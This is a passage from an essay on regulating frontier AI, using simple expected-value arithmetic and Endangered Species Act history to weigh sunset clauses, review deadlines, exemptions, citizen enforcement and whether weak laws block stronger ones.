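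Suppose the light rule costs 1 unit a year and averts a loss of 100 in any year when AI is dangerous. The sceptic, now at 2%, thinks next year's estimate is equally likely to be 0.5% or 3.5%. The sceptic therefore expects a permanent rule to be worth 1 unit next year, and a rule they could let expire to be worth 1.25, because they would keep it only if their estimate rose. But each year of the rule is worth 19 units to the alarmed party. If the sceptic has the deciding vote and there is an even chance that they let the rule expire, the alarmed party expects to lose 9.5 units. A sunset clause is therefore a large concession by the alarmed party, and it is sensible only if the sceptic would otherwise vote no.

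The effect of a review deadline depends on what happens when officials miss it, as the history of the Endangered Species Act shows. The 1978 amendments gave officials two years to make a final decision on each proposal to protect a species. If they missed the deadline, they had to withdraw the proposal, and in 1979 they withdrew more than 1,500. Congress replaced this rule in 1982 with a one-year limit. A deadline for reviewing AI models would have a similar effect if a model counted as approved whenever the regulator ran out of time. If it counted as forbidden, delay would favour the people who wanted to stop it.

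Delegation postpones the disagreement about hard cases until an official has to decide one. Congress gave the hardest cases under the Endangered Species Act to an exemption committee, nicknamed the "God Squad". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026), the committee granted only two exemptions in its first five decades, in 1979 and 1992. On 31 March 2026 it granted a third, for oil and gas activities in the Gulf of Mexico. The Act requires the committee to grant an exemption if the Secretary of Defense finds it necessary for national security, and the Secretary had made that finding for the first time.

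The exemption could affect the Rice's whale. The most recent official estimate, from 2022, put the population at 51, and in 2025 the government's own biologists found that oil and gas activities could threaten the whales' survival without precautions. Several groups have sued. Whatever the courts decide, officials were able to set aside a central duty of the Act without a vote in Congress, using a clause that nobody had used for decades. Supporters of an AI law should expect future officials to use every exception in it, including one for national security.

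Congress let citizens sue to enforce the Endangered Species Act, partly guarding against officials who do too little. From fiscal year 2005 through 2015, organizations filed 141 lawsuits over missed deadlines, involving 1,441 species, according to a government audit cited by E&E News. Critics complain about the legal fees and say the settlements let activists set the agencies' priorities. Under California's SB 53, by contrast, only the attorney general can sue. People sceptical of AI risk would probably prefer that, while people alarmed about the risk would have more reason to trust a law that others could enforce too.

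### Whether weak rules block strong ones

Some people who want strict rules on AI object that a weak rule uses up political will. Legislators can tell voters they have dealt with the problem, and campaigners who have spent years on one bill may struggle to raise money for another. Others reply that a weak rule builds the staff, evidence and habits that a strong one needs.

In the example, the light rule is worth 19 units to the alarmed party and the strict rule is worth 50. Even if adopting the light rule made the strict one impossible, the alarmed party should accept it unless the strict rule would otherwise have had more than a 38% chance of passing. If the light rule only reduced that chance, the case for accepting it would be stronger.

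The sceptic faces the opposite problem, because the light rule is worth 1 unit to them but the strict rule would leave them 40 units worse off. If the strict rule has no chance without the light one, the sceptic should reject the light rule once they think it gives the strict rule more than about a 2.4% chance. Advocates who argue publicly that a modest law will lead to a tougher one may therefore reassure their allies but lose the sceptic's support.

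The laws on endangered species support the reply. The 1966 law let officials identify threatened species and buy land for them. A 1969 law extended the list to species worldwide and banned imports of listed species. In 1972 Nixon asked for a stronger law, saying the 1969 law did not let officials act early enough to save a vanishing species. The weak laws gave Congress a list, a group of responsible officials and known failures to fix.

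The same history also contains evidence for the objection. According to Burger, the bills introduced in 1973 still contained a qualification like the one in the 1966 law. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, warned that this wording would let agencies always put their other purposes first. The Senate's first version kept a similar phrase, and the strict wording survived only because negotiators from the two chambers chose the House's version of that section. The weak law's wording had become the standard draft, and advocates had to argue for its removal. The environmental movement was also growing quickly after the first Earth Day in 1970, so Congress might have passed a strict law even without the earlier ones.

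The Universal Declaration is similarly ambiguous. It led to binding treaties, as its supporters had hoped, but only after 18 years, and governments could join one treaty without joining the other.

For AI, the evidence is recent and mixed. California passed a disclosure law in 2025, and by the end of 2026 members of Congress had proposed audits, approval before release and a power to block models. The disclosure law evidently did not end demand for regulation, but several incidents and an election came in between, and either may better explain the new proposals. By contrast, Jacobson and colleagues suggest that some state legislators accepted mild AI rules partly to prevent stricter ones. A better test would be to compare California, New York and Illinois over several years with similar states that passed no law on frontier models, and see which went on to adopt audits or limits.

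The content of a weak rule probably matters more than its weakness. A reporting law that gives a regulator data and staff makes a stronger law easier to write, even if it reduces the pressure to pass one. A federal disclosure law that overrides stronger state laws directly prevents stricter rules, whatever its effect on political will. Someone whose long-term goal is strict rules has good reason to support the reporting law and oppose the override.
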